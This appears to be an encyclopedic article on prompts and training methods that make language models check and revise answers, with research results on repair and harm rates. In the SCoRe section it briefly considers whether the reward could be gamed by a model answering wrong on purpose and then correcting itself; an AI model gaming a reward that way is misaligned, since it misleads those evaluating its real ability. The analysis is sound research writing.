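# Rethink templates: asking language models to check and revise an answer before giving it

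## What is a rethink template?

A rethink template is fixed text, placed around a question, that instructs a language model to work out an answer, check it, and then keep or change it before finalizing it. There is no single standard template. Researchers and developers use the word "rethink" loosely for many prompts, tagged reply formats and training methods based on this idea. The simplest versions are appealing because the model checks its own answer, so they don't require a better model or an outside expert.

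### Why a draft can change the answer

A language model writes its reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Each new token depends on the question, any instructions around it, and whatever the model has already written. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for developers who run open models, explains that this is also true of chat. The model receives the conversation as a single sequence of tokens, with special markers to show who is speaking, and continues that sequence.

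So a written draft isn't scratch paper that disappears once the model has used it. It becomes part of the input to everything after it. Han, Di and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models*, write this dependence as a product of probabilities. For one draft and one round of checking, it comes to

P(draft, check, answer | question) = P(draft | question) × P(check | question, draft) × P(answer | question, draft, check)

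where the upright bar means "given". The last factor is the one to look at. The answer depends on the draft and on the check, so a check can pull a wrong draft toward a right answer, and it can just as well pull a right draft toward a wrong one. Nothing in the formula favours either direction.

A model's answer depends on the reasoning it has already written, so early errors can make the answer worse, though later text can undo part of the damage. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) tested this by inserting errors into models' written reasoning and letting the models continue from there. Accuracy dropped meaningfully for every model except DeepSeek's R1. Yet all the models recovered some of the time within the same reply, even those whose makers had never advertised training them to correct themselves.

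### The terms

The *template* is the fixed text and format around a question, including any tags the reply must use. A *direct answer* is a reply that gives only the answer. *Chain-of-thought* is reasoning the model writes out before its answer. The *draft answer* is the first answer the model reaches, which it may still change. The *final answer* is the one an evaluator scores or a user sees, and *committing* here means giving that answer. The *rethink step* is the part of a template that asks the model to check its draft answer and keep or change it.

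Many templates leave room for checking but contain no rethink step. *TongSearch-QR* (2025), a paper on reasoning about search queries, uses a common one, a standing instruction to put the reasoning between one pair of tags and the answer between another. The model may well double-check itself in the reasoning part, but the template doesn't require it to.

*Processing* is everything that happens to the text before the model reads it and after it replies, including formatting, worked examples, length limits, the removal of tags, and answer extraction (the rule or program that picks the final answer out of the reply). lm-evaluation-harness' *chat templates*, a manual page for a program that runs benchmark tests, describes settings that add a system instruction, insert the markers a chat model expects, or start the model's reply for it with "The answer is:". Hugging Face shows two chat models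 built on the same base model, Mistral-7B, that expect different markers around the user's message, and warns that the wrong markers would make either one drastically worse. A model can therefore do badly under a rethink template for reasons unrelated to rethinking.

### One question, four templates

If Terry eats two yogurts a day and yogurts cost 5 dollars for four, how much does Terry spend on yogurt in 30 days? Terry eats 60 yogurts, or 15 packs of four, so the right answer is 75 dollars.

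The table shows this question with four templates. The replies in the first three rows are invented. The last row condenses a real exchange with OpenAI's GPT-3.5. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reprints the exchange in full.

| Template | Text the model reads | Text the model writes | Where the answer becomes final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | The question, then "Reply with the number only." | "75" | At once: 75 |
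| Chain-of-thought | The question, then "Explain your reasoning, then give the number." | "Two a day for 30 days is 60 yogurts. That makes 15 packs. 15 × 5 = 75. Answer: 75" | At the end of the reasoning: 75 |
| Single tagged reply | The question, then "Write a first solution in a draft tag, examine it in a check tag, and put your number in an answer tag." | Draft tag: "One yogurt costs 1.25. 30 × 1.25 = 37.50." Check tag: "That counts one yogurt a day, but Terry eats two. The total doubles." Answer tag: "75" | In the answer tag: 75. The 37.50 was a draft |
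| Two-turn review | First the question, with a request to explain. Later the question again, the model's whole first reply, and a request to find problems with it and improve it | First: half a pack a day costs 2.50, and 2.50 × 30 = 75. Later: a pack lasts two days, so the sum should be 2.50 × 15 = 37.50 | In the last reply: 37.50. The 75 has become a draft |

Under the direct template, the model gives its answer in the first token or two, with no written working before it. With chain-of-thought, the model has already written the 60 and the 15 when it writes 75, so the last step is easy. In the tagged reply, the model finds a real error when it checks its work. The program that reads the reply must take the total only from the answer tag. If it took the first total in the reply, it would mark a correct reply wrong.

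In the last row, the review made a correct answer wrong. GPT-3.5 first answered 75, which was right. Because the follow-up message instructed it to find problems, it then introduced an error, multiplying a daily cost by the number of two-day periods. The 75 looked like a final answer until the follow-up arrived, and it was a draft only because the experimenters had planned to ask again. Huang and colleagues in fact split the follow-up into two messages, one for criticism and one for the improved answer, which makes three calls to the model in all.

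### Where the revision happens

The works that use the word "rethink", or study the same thing under the name "self-correction", differ mostly in where they put the revision.

Some templates put the rethink inside a reasoning trace, the working that a reasoning model writes before it answers. Armin Ronacher, a software developer, pointed out in August 2026 that these traces "really are just text". In the format of GPT-OSS, a model from OpenAI, one marker opens an analysis section and another opens the final answer, and a parser sends the two to different places. The model can change its mind in the analysis section without being asked. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2026) concludes that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use such moves, which its base version could largely make already. *Learning Self-Correction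 in Vision-Language Models via Rollout Augmentation* (Ding, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) defines a tidier version for models that take images as well as text, in which the model writes a first response, a special marker token and a second response in one uninterrupted output. Forced Rethinking, a training technique from *VL-Rethinker* (Wang, Qu and colleagues, 2025), adds a trigger phrase after a first response.

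Other designs give the revision a labelled place in the reply. Han and colleagues' prompt is a real example of the tagged template above. The model first writes a complete solution inside a tag named "answer". It then evaluates that solution inside a "critic" tag, which must end with a single letter, T for correct or F for incorrect. The model must stop after a T, but after an F it must write a corrected solution inside a "revised" tag. Despite its name, the "answer" tag holds a draft, which becomes final only if the letter is T. One of their training examples asks how many swaps between neighbours it takes for person 100 and person 1000 in a line to trade places. The first solution gives 900. The critique ends in F because that solution moved only one of the two people, and the revised solution gives 1,799.

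The revision can also happen in a second call to the model, as in the yogurt exchange, but designs differ in what that call includes. Huang and colleagues keep the whole conversation. In *Think Twice*, Tian, Zhao and colleagues (2025) send the original question and the previous answer with a request to answer again. They leave out the earlier reasoning, on the theory that it would hold the model to its old mistake. Reasoning can also be dropped without the researchers choosing this, so two teams could use what they think is the same two-call template but give their models quite different text. OpenAI's developer page *Reasoning models* describes a conversation in which the visible text carries over from turn to turn but the reasoning tokens do not. According to Anthropic's documentation, whether reasoning carries over in Claude models depends on the version.

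The prompt for the extra call can also be more specific than "check your answer". A prompt in *ReThinker* (2026) requests a structured critique that summarizes the steps of an initial solution, extracts its answer, and lists things to improve. *Thinking with Nothinking Calibration* (2025) describes a method that gets two answers to each question, one with reasoning and one without, and makes a further call only if they disagree. The prompt for that call includes both answers and tells the model to rethink if both are wrong.

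"Rethink" has at least one sense that doesn't refer to these templates. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026) had models answer a multiple-choice question, then withdrew a piece of the evidence and asked again. Models often abandoned an answer that the remaining evidence still supported. This is a useful warning about how easily a follow-up message can make a model drop a good answer, but those models were responding to changed information, whereas a rethink step leaves the question unchanged.

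### Revising an answer and taking it back

A rethink step happens before the model gives the user its answer. Correcting a mistake after that means retracting the answer, and the user may already have acted on it.

Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, define retraction as a model's immediate acknowledgement that the answer it has just given is wrong, whether or not it then finds a right one. They asked three small models questions such as the name of a politician born in New York City, started each reply with a wrong answer the model itself had previously produced, and let the model continue. They used only answers that the model could recognise as wrong when asked a separate question, such as where the politician was born. The models seldom retracted these answers, with rates ranging from 1.5% to about 26%, the highest being for Llama 3.1 8B on one dataset. Without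 a prompt to check, a model may leave a wrong answer standing even when it has the knowledge to fix it, which is a fair argument for putting a rethink step in the template.

Yang and Jia excluded reasoning models from the study because those models constantly retract statements while reasoning. The words "wait, that's not right" are a harmless revision in a hidden trace but a retraction in a visible reply. The software around the model determines which of these they are, and it can get this wrong. For example, if GPT-5.5 treats an interim update as its final answer, OpenAI advises developers to check that their code preserves a field recording each message's phase.

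### With and without outside help

Huang and colleagues use the term *intrinsic self-correction* for a model revising its own draft with no new outside information. Correction that uses outside information is externally informed. The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists the usual sources of that information: tools such as code interpreters, knowledge from a search engine, human feedback, stronger models, and answer keys. An earlier survey, *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models* (2023), sorts methods mainly by whether correction happens during training, during generation or afterward. The source of the information matters more than the timing for judging a rethink template. If a program fails a unit test, the error message gives the model information it could not have got by rereading its own work.

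Answer keys are the troublesome case because an experiment can use them without appearing to help the model. Huang and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and it scored 75.9% with no revision. When they used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising, accuracy rose to 84.3%. When the model had to decide for itself, accuracy fell to 75.1% after one round and 74.7% after two. Although the model was never given the correct answers, using them to stop revision meant that it could fix wrong drafts but not spoil correct ones, which turned a small loss into a gain of more than eight points.

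Kamoi and colleagues rightly call it unrealistic to use the correct answers to decide when a model should revise, because anyone who has those answers doesn't need to ask the model. The same arrangement is sensible in training, where the developer does have the answers. *Thinker* (2025) describes a training task in which the model answers quickly, verifies that answer and then makes a slower attempt. The slower attempt takes place only if the quick answer is wrong, and its prompt opens by telling the model so. This is a problem only if someone treats a score from such a run as evidence of what the model can do alone.

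Anyone thinking of adding a rethink step therefore needs to know whether, across many questions, revision fixes more drafts than it spoils. If accuracy does rise, they also need to know whether it would still be higher than with a template without the step that had equally clear instructions, used as much computation, and had its replies read by the same rules.

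## How are prompts for checking and revising written?

A developer can add a rethink step without retraining the model, either by changing the text around the question or by calling the model again. The designs differ in what the model reads when it checks its draft, how the request is worded, what decides whether to keep the draft, and when the process stops. Each design guards against a particular failure, but most make another more likely.

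### What the model reads when it checks

The obvious choice is to show the model all the earlier work. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) does this with one model and three prompts. The draft prompt asks for a first attempt. The feedback prompt contains the question and the attempt, and asks for comments. The revision prompt adds those comments and asks for a better version. The program repeats the feedback and revision steps for up to four rounds. Each revision prompt also includes all earlier versions and the comments on them, so the model can avoid repeating a mistake. The last version becomes the final answer.

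These prompts rely mostly on examples. The sample feedback specifies what to change and how. For a program that adds the numbers from 1 to N in a loop, the feedback says the loop is slow and suggests the formula n(n+1)/2, which the revision uses. This helps prevent a second attempt in which the model tries to improve the answer without a specific change to make. Specific feedback matters more on some tasks than others. When ChatGPT had to reverse the sentiment of a text, it scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and 0 with none. For speeding up code, the scores were much closer, at 27.5, 26.0 and 24.8.

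Self-Refine helped most on tasks where a draft could be improved in many ways. GPT-4's score for writing a sentence that includes up to 30 given concepts rose from 15 to 45, though Huang and colleagues later objected that the draft prompt had stated this requirement less clearly than the feedback prompt. On maths problems, none of the three models gained more than 0.2 points, and ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" for 94% of the answers. Madaan and colleagues read 35 failed revisions and attributed 61% to feedback that suggested the wrong fix, 33% to feedback that put the error in the wrong place, and only 6% to the model misapplying good feedback. The weak part is the feedback step, where the model has to find flaws in working it has just produced.

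Later designs kept the loop and changed its parts. The correction prompt in *SETS* (2025) contains a set of earlier answers, each with an analysis, and requests a new solution. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) keeps a separate critique for complex open-ended questions but drops it for word games, where the model is given its answer and revises it. For maths, reasoning models that check their work before answering have largely replaced the loop. *R2-Write* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that these models check their work much less when writing prose, and uses a draft-feedback-revise loop to produce training examples. A separate judge model scores each version, and the program keeps a revision only if its score went up. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) also uses such a loop to make training data,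 but with one model as both writer and judge.

A model that rereads a false statement of its own tends to repeat it. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, tried to prevent this by hiding the draft during the check. Their method has four steps:

1. The model drafts a reply. In their example, ChatGPT lists politicians born in New York City and includes Hillary Clinton.
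2. The model reads the question and the draft, and writes check questions, such as "Where was Hillary Clinton born?"
3. The model answers the check questions. It correctly answers that Clinton was born in Chicago.
4. The model reads the draft together with the check questions and answers, and writes a corrected reply without Clinton.

Their experiments, which used Meta's Llama 65B, compared several ways to carry out step 3. In the joint version, the model writes the check questions and their answers together, with the draft still in the prompt. The two-step version puts the questions in a new prompt without the draft. The factored version gives each question its own prompt, so neither the draft nor the other answers can influence the answer.

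Hiding the draft made the lists more accurate. When questions asked for people of some profession born in some city, 17% of the names in the original lists were right, compared with 29% for the joint version, 32% for the factored version and 36% for the two-step version. The method can work because models are often more accurate when answering individual questions than when writing lists. Llama answered about 70% of the individual check questions correctly.

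Much of the improvement, however, came from deleting names. The two-step version cut wrong names from 2.95 to 0.68 per question, but it also cut right ones from 0.59 to 0.38, so the average list shrank from about three and a half names to one. The trade-off was better on a harder set of lists, where the factored version removed more than half of the wrong entries and hardly any of the right ones. Whether a shorter list with fewer errors is better depends on what the user wants it for.

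For biographies, Dhuliawala and colleagues added a call that compares each check answer with the draft and flags contradictions. This raised a factual accuracy score from 63.7 to 71.4, compared with 55.9 for the original drafts. But their own example shows how the call can go wrong. The draft mentions the US annexation of Texas in 1845, and the check question asks when Texas seceded from Mexico, which was in 1836. They write that the call should detect an inconsistency, but both dates are right because secession and annexation were different events. A check question about a slightly different fact can therefore lead the model to remove a true statement.

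Hiding the draft also doesn't help a model that has the fact wrong. Dhuliawala and colleagues suggested adding a search engine, and *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) combines the method with retrieved documents for this reason. With outside sources added, the method is no longer intrinsic self-correction.

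Tian and colleagues take a middle course with Multi-round Thinking, which passes on the old answer without its reasoning. Each new answer can go into another prompt, again with the words "and please re-answer". The drawback is that the method discards sound reasoning along with faulty reasoning, while a wrong answer can still influence the next attempt.

The reported gains look modest when converted into questions, because AIME 2024, a set of problems from an American high-school maths competition, has only 30. With one extra round, DeepSeek-R1 went from 79.7% to 82.0%, a gain of about 0.7 of a question, and QwQ-32B, a smaller reasoning model, went from 80.3% to 82.1%. After three extra rounds, QwQ-32B reached 83.1%, a total gain of about 0.8 of a question. These scores are averages, because Tian and colleagues sampled 32 answers to each question. The gains of 0.7 and 0.8 amount to roughly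 22 and 27 more right answers out of 960. Repeated sampling makes the averages steadier for these 30 questions, but we can't tell from it whether 30 other questions would show the same gains.

There is some reason to think the effect is real. All five models tested improved on AIME in the second round, by between 1.5 and 3.9 points. But QwQ-32B used about three times as many tokens for four rounds as for one. The experiments also didn't include a version that kept the old reasoning, so they don't show that removing it caused the improvement.

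A second call could also contain only the question. This keeps the draft from misleading the model, but it also prevents the model from correcting the draft. The second answer is then another independent attempt, and the developer needs a rule, such as a majority vote, for choosing between the answers.

### How the request is worded

In the yogurt example, GPT-3.5 spoiled a correct answer after being told to find problems. This wording is meant to keep the model from replying that everything looks good, but it presupposes that there are problems and can lead the model to invent one. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) tested the effect of prompt wording on Llama3-8B-Instruct. A prompt that encouraged confidence made the model keep more of its right answers but fix fewer of its wrong ones. A prompt that encouraged criticism had the opposite effect. The paper concludes that changing the prompt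 can hardly improve both at once.

One response is to make the request as neutral as possible. *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) names two conditions for successful revision, unbiased prompts and a temperature of zero, which makes the model always pick its most likely next token. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) wrote five versions of a request, ranging from strongly encouraging the model to keep its answer to strongly encouraging it to switch. The neutral version tells the model to check for consistency and change its answer only if the passage clearly contradicts it. On average, all five versions lowered accuracy on a set of yes/no questions, though the neutral one lowered it the least.

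A neutrally worded request may still refer to text that isn't in the prompt. Zhang's default request for other runs is for the model to double-check "the reasoning above". But Zhang describes the prompt as containing only the question, the previous final answer and the request, so there may be no reasoning to check. Anyone who reuses a published prompt should check that it matches the text the model will receive.

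The form of a check question matters too. A yes/no question such as "Was Clinton born in New York?" contains the claim being checked, while an open question such as "Where was Clinton born?" does not. Dhuliawala and colleagues noticed that ChatGPT tended to agree with the claim in a yes/no question whether or not it was true. In their factored version, open questions gave lists that were 22% right, compared with 19% for yes/no questions. The difference is small and comes from 55 test questions, but open questions take no extra effort to ask.

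Another problem with long answers is that a model may rewrite many sentences when only one needs fixing. A revision prompt in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) addresses this explicitly. It supplies text from Wikipedia and tells the model to correct errors and fill gaps. It also tells the model to copy unchanged any part that is already correct and complete, though this works only if the model can identify those parts.

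### Who decides whether the draft stands

Self-Refine returns the newest version by default, so a bad last revision replaces a good draft. Madaan and colleagues had this problem when the model was inventing acronyms, because a revision could improve one quality and worsen another. To fix this, they had the model score each version on several qualities and used the scores to choose the output.

Zhang's prompt for arithmetic requires an explicit verdict. It tells the model to act as a verifier rather than solve the problem again, and to keep the previous answer unless it can identify a concrete contradiction. The model must reply with either KEEP and the old answer or CHANGE and a corrected one, and a program applies the verdict. Han and colleagues' T or F letter serves a similar purpose within a single reply. An explicit verdict guards against accidental revision, in which the model finds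 no real error but ends its check with a different number.

The drawback is that the check may do nothing. Zhang ran this prompt with OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, on the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K. The model's first answers were right on 533. It then replied KEEP 869 times, and the program defaulted to keeping the answer another 432 times. The review fixed none of the nearly 800 wrong answers and spoiled none of the right ones, so the final count was again 533. Accuracy figures alone would not reveal this, because they would be the same if repairs and errors had cancelled out.

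Other models responded very differently to this type of prompt. Llama-3.1-8B returned 731 CHANGE verdicts, and its accuracy rose from 17.5% to 43.0%. Zhang classed about half of Qwen2.5-32B's replies as failed changes. Its accuracy was 37.1% when the program applied the KEEP and CHANGE rule, close to the initial 37.9%, but zero when the program graded the second reply directly. Much of the outcome depended on the program's rule for handling bad replies, which does not appear in the prompt.

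Another approach makes revision depend on the model's confidence. In *Confidence Matters* (2024), Li, Chen and colleagues proposed an "If-or-Else" prompt that tells the model to keep its answer if it is very confident and otherwise to update it. Chen, Qu and Wang (2026) explain in *The Calibration Floor* that this approach targets over-criticism, where a model abandons right answers that it had good reason to trust. They also reran a published confidence-based procedure word for word on newer models and did not reproduce its gain.

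In *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification* (2025), the model first states its confidence from 0 to 100. If the score is low, a further prompt tells it to pause and explore another approach "that is likely to raise your confidence". This request is odd because a model can become more confident by finding either a better argument or a more comfortable one, and either would satisfy the prompt.

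All confidence-based designs miss confident mistakes, because they revise only the drafts the model is unsure about. They need the model to be less confident when it is wrong. If confidence is unrelated to correctness, they revise right and wrong drafts at the same rate, which has the same effect as revising every draft, only smaller.

A developer can train a small separate program, called a gate, to decide which drafts to revise, rather than asking the model how confident it is. Zhang's gates use features of the first reply, such as the probabilities the model assigned to its answer and whether the answer was in the right format. A gate runs before the second call, so it avoids that call whenever it keeps the draft. A program that compares both answers afterward has more information but always needs the second call.

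Zhang describes the results for gates as exploratory, and they are mixed. On one set of yes/no questions, Qwen2.5-7B answered 80.8% correctly at first, 72.3% after revising every answer, and 86.0% with a gate. On a test of causal reasoning, revising every answer raised Qwen3-Coder-30B's accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, but with the gate it stayed at 56.1%. Training a gate also requires questions with known answers, so adding one loses some of the simplicity that made a rethink prompt attractive.

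### When the process stops

A fixed number of rounds is the simplest stopping rule. Chen and colleagues allow two reviews and stop early if the answer hasn't changed. This avoids needless reviews, but it also stops early when the model repeats a mistake. Conversations that keep every previous answer, as in *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (2025), get longer with each round and give the model more old answers to copy.

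A prompt in *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) tells the model to commit to its current best answer if it notices itself rereading the question or going in circles. This should keep it from deliberating endlessly. After the answer, the model writes any remaining doubts in a self-reflection and then gives a confidence score. Because the reflection comes too late to change the answer, even a justified doubt can only lower the score.

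Budget forcing can keep a model reasoning past the point where it would have stopped. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *s1* with s1-32B, a model they had trained on 1,000 examples of written reasoning. The technique doesn't change the model's weights. When the model produces the marker that ends its reasoning, the program removes the marker, adds the word "Wait" and lets the model continue. In their example, the model first counts two r's in "raspberry". After "Wait", it rereads the question, counts again and gets three. The program can also cut reasoning short by inserting the end marker once the model reaches a token limit.

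The technique is meant to prevent a premature answer. In its best-known result, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 50% to 57%, or from 15 correct answers to 17. Muennighoff and colleagues also tested whether the choice of word matters by blocking the end marker twice and adding different words. The table converts their percentages into numbers of correct answers.

| What the program did | AIME 2024 (of 30) | MATH500 (of 500) | GPQA Diamond (of 198) |
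|---|---|---|---|
| Let the model stop | 15 | 465 | 114 |
| Blocked the stop, added nothing | 15 | 451 | 109 |
| Added "Alternatively" | 15 | 461 | 118 |
| Added "Hmm" | 15 | 465 | 118 |
| Added "Wait" | 16 | 465 | 118 |

With "Wait", the model answered one more AIME question correctly than with "Hmm". Leaving out the word altogether made a larger difference, with 14 fewer right answers on MATH500, a set of competition maths problems. Some kind of cue therefore seems to help a model that has to keep going, but these results give little evidence that "Wait" is special or that keeping going helps much. Muennighoff and colleagues found that the benefit levelled off at six interruptions, and that too many could send the model into repetitive loops.

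Later tests have been less encouraging. Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, tested s1 and four other models on AIME 2024. When "Wait" was added more than four times, s1's accuracy fluctuated because the model kept changing its answer to the same problem. In an example with an easier question, a model first said 9.11 was larger than 9.8, corrected itself after one "Wait", and returned to the wrong answer after another. Wu also argues that most of s1's apparent improvement with longer reasoning comes from the other half of budget forcing, which cuts reasoning short. This lowers accuracy at shorter lengths, so accuracy appears to rise with length even if reasoning past the natural stopping point adds nothing.

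In repeated runs with the four other models, adding "Wait" twice raised accuracy by at most 3.3 points, equivalent to one question, and one model didn't improve. After the first "Wait", between 70% and 99% of answers stayed the same. DeepSeek-V3 often generated a statement that it would re-check its work and then repeated its previous reply word for word. Raising the temperature made the replies more varied but lowered accuracy for most of the models. For these four models, Wu sent the whole conversation back with "Wait" added. This is closer to a one-word review prompt than to s1's procedure of editing inside a reasoning trace, so the results may not fully apply to that procedure.

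Muennighoff and colleagues had suggested rotating through several phrases to avoid loops. *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) rotated through "Wait", "Alternatively", "But hold on" and "But wait". In one comparison, a model trained with the paper's method did better than its rivals with two, four or six added phrases, but its performance fell with eight. A rival version's performance declined throughout. A model's training evidently affects whether it benefits from the added phrases.

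A November 2026 test suggests the same thing. *Budget Internalization* took a version of Qwen3.5-4B that had learned to reason within about 4,000 tokens, discarded its final answer, removed the end marker and added "Wait". The model used more tokens, but the extra reasoning did not restore the usual gains from thinking longer. Wu objects more generally that any loop that can both repair and spoil an answer is not guaranteed to stop at a good moment unless something outside the model indicates when the answer is right.

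## How are models trained to revise before answering?

A rethink prompt can only draw on abilities the model already has, and many models are bad at finding mistakes in their own work. Training changes the model itself, and may teach it to make better use of a rethink step or to check its work without a prompt. Or it may only improve the first draft, which raises the final score without making revision any better.

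### Learning from answers a program can check

Most recent methods use reinforcement learning on questions with known answers. The model writes several replies to each question, and a program scores them, usually 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training then makes replies that beat the group's average more likely and the others less likely. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used version, the strength of this push is called the advantage:

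advantage = (score − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group's scores

If two of eight replies are right, the average is 0.25. Each right reply then has an advantage of about 1.7, and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. When Wang and colleagues trained the largest VL-Rethinker model, the share of examples with a nonzero advantage fell from about 40% to below 20%. DAPO, a later variant that several papers use as a baseline, filters out questions whose replies are all right or all wrong.

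This procedure gives a model the same reward for correcting a mistake as for avoiding it, so it does not specifically reward revision.

### Why copying corrections can fail

A more obvious approach is supervised fine-tuning, in which a developer collects examples of a wrong answer followed by a right one and trains the model to imitate them.

In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) trained Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to revise its answers to competition maths problems. The model solved each problem, then received a message saying there might be an error and asking it to correct any error. One training set contained the model's own successful corrections. Another paired wrong solutions with right solutions to the same problems. Each set also had an extended version that added examples in which both answers were right, which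 should teach a model to leave right answers unchanged.

The table converts the results to counts out of 500 test problems. The repair rate is the share of wrong drafts that revision corrects, and the harm rate is the share of correct drafts that revision makes wrong.

| Training examples | Right at first | Right after revision | Repair rate | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 263 | 207 | 10% | 30% |
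| The model's successful corrections | 277 | 206 | 12% | 35% |
| The same, plus right answers that stay right | 268 | 270 | 6% | 4% |
| Wrong solutions paired with right ones | 262 | 271 | 11% | 7% |
| The same, plus right answers that stay right | 275 | 275 | 0% | 0% |

Training the model to copy successful corrections didn't stop it from changing right answers to wrong ones. Adding the extra examples did stop this, but it also made the model correct fewer wrong answers. In the last row, revision didn't change which problems the model got right. With the best of the four training sets, the model gained nine right answers from revision.

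Kumar and colleagues trace this to two problems. The first is that the mistakes in the training examples differ from those the trained model makes. As training on the paired solutions continued, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of answers from its original version but worse at correcting its own new ones. In a coding test, training on pairs likewise raised a model's success at repairing faulty programs written by PaLM 2, an older Google model, from 47.3% to 59.8%. But when the same model revised its own programs, its accuracy fell from 56.1% to 54.3%.

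The second problem is that the model learns to change little or nothing. The models trained on corrections often made no edits on their second attempt. If most of a good correction is copied from the draft, a model can easily learn to copy the whole draft.

### How SCoRe rewards a real correction

Kumar and colleagues developed SCoRe (Self-Correction via Reinforcement Learning), which addresses the mismatch by training the model on mistakes it currently makes. But reinforcement learning alone didn't stop the model from leaving its answers unchanged. When the researchers rewarded only the second attempt, both attempts improved but the gap between them didn't widen. A model can get the second answer right by fixing a wrong draft or by getting the draft right and repeating it, and both strategies can earn full reward on the training problems.

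SCoRe therefore has two stages. In the first stage, the model earns reward for a correct second answer, and a strong penalty keeps its first answers close to the original model's. Since the first answers can't improve much, the model has to earn its reward by revising them.

Stage two rewards both attempts and adds a bonus for progress to the second:

second-attempt reward = r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁)

Here r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is a positive number, ideally above 1. The reward is 1 + α when the model corrects a wrong answer, 1 when a right answer stays right, 0 when a wrong answer stays wrong, and −α when the model changes a right answer to a wrong one. The model gets no bonus for rewording an answer that was already right.

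The formula could still reward a model for deliberately getting its first answer wrong and then correcting it. With the first attempt's reward included, the total is (1 − α)r₁ + (1 + α)r₂, so a right first answer lowers the total if α is above 1. There is no sign that this happened, since first-attempt accuracy was 60.0% both with and without the bonus.

In one published example, the model is told that n leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7 and has to find the remainder for (n+2)(n+4)(n+6). The trained model first multiplies 4 × 6 × 8 to get 192 and wrongly gives the remainder as 1. On the second attempt, it replaces the 8 with 1 before multiplying, gets 24, and correctly answers 3.

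Across the 500 problems, SCoRe got 300 right at first and 322 after revision. It repaired 29 wrong answers (a repair rate of 14.5%) and spoiled 7 right ones (a harm rate of 2.3%). The original model repaired 23 and spoiled 79, so most of the improvement came from spoiling fewer right answers. Removing either new part of the method lowered the final number of right answers, to 313 without the bonus and 307 without stage one.

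Kumar and colleagues report that SCoRe raised accuracy after revision by 23 points, from 41.4% to 64.4%. That figure overstates the method's benefit, because the original model's revisions lowered its accuracy so much. A better comparison is with a model trained by the same kind of reinforcement learning to answer only once, which scored 61.8% (309 of 500 problems). SCoRe solved 13 more problems than that model, using two replies per problem instead of one.

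Another test held the number of replies equal, at 32 per problem. Taking the most common of 32 independent answers raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while generating 16 answers, revising each once and taking the most common revised answer raised it by 10.5. This is better evidence that revising helped more than extra attempts. Revision also helped SCoRe more than the original model on HumanEval, a coding test, where SCoRe went from 52.4% to 64.6% and the original model from 53.7% to 56.7%. These results are from 2024, with models that Google has since replaced, and the training covered only one round of revision.

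### Forced Rethinking

SCoRe trains a model to respond to a request for revision. Forced Rethinking, the technique in VL-Rethinker, is meant to make the model revise without one. Wang and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-VL-Instruct, a model that reads images as well as text. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised its scores but didn't reliably get it to check its work, although text-only models had often picked up the habit from similar training. So they put the habit into the training text themselves:

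1. The model writes a first response, y₁.
2. For a fraction of these responses, the program appends a trigger and lets the model continue. The full text is y = y₁ + trigger + y₂.
3. The program keeps only the extended responses that end in a correct answer, and at most two of them per question.
4. An imitation loss, added to the usual reinforcement learning, trains the model to reproduce the kept responses.

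The three triggers are "Wait, does it seem right?", "Wait, there might be a mistake" and "Wait, let's double check". The program uses them on only some responses because they make the model produce text it wouldn't normally write, and too much of that could disrupt what it already does well.

The filter in step 3 is based only on the final answer, so it keeps examples where the model corrected an error and examples where the first response was already right and the check changed nothing. A model trained to imitate both may learn to write "wait" more than it learns to find errors.

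Budget forcing also adds a "Wait", but while the model is answering a user's question. Here the program adds triggers only during training. After training, the model sometimes rethinks on its own, and how often it did so varied widely between benchmarks.

The paper tests the 7-billion-parameter version with and without Forced Rethinking. The table also includes a model trained with plain GRPO. The middle column adds Selective Sample Replay, which reuses earlier replies that had large advantages so that fewer training examples are wasted.

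| Benchmark | Plain GRPO | With replay, no Forced Rethinking | With replay and Forced Rethinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathVision | 26.0 | 29.8 | 32.3 |
| MathVista | 70.9 | 72.4 | 74.9 |
| MathVerse | 51.4 | 53.2 | 54.2 |
| MMMU-Pro | 38.8 | 40.9 | 41.7 |
| EMMA | 26.2 | 29.5 | 29.7 |

Forced Rethinking added 2.5 points on MathVision and MathVista, two tests of maths with pictures, and about a point or less on the other three tests. On EMMA, which covers several subjects, it added 0.2 points, while the better choice of training examples had added 3.3.

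Wang and colleagues also compared training with forcing a rethink at test time. When they made the model trained without Forced Rethinking reconsider every answer, its MathVision score rose by 2.49%, compared with 8.46% for the model trained with it. These relative gains equal about 0.7 and 2.5 points, and the larger one is the MathVision gain already shown in the table. The comparison suggests that training helped more than the trigger alone. The forced model sometimes changed right answers to wrong ones, and it couldn't skip the rethink when none was needed.

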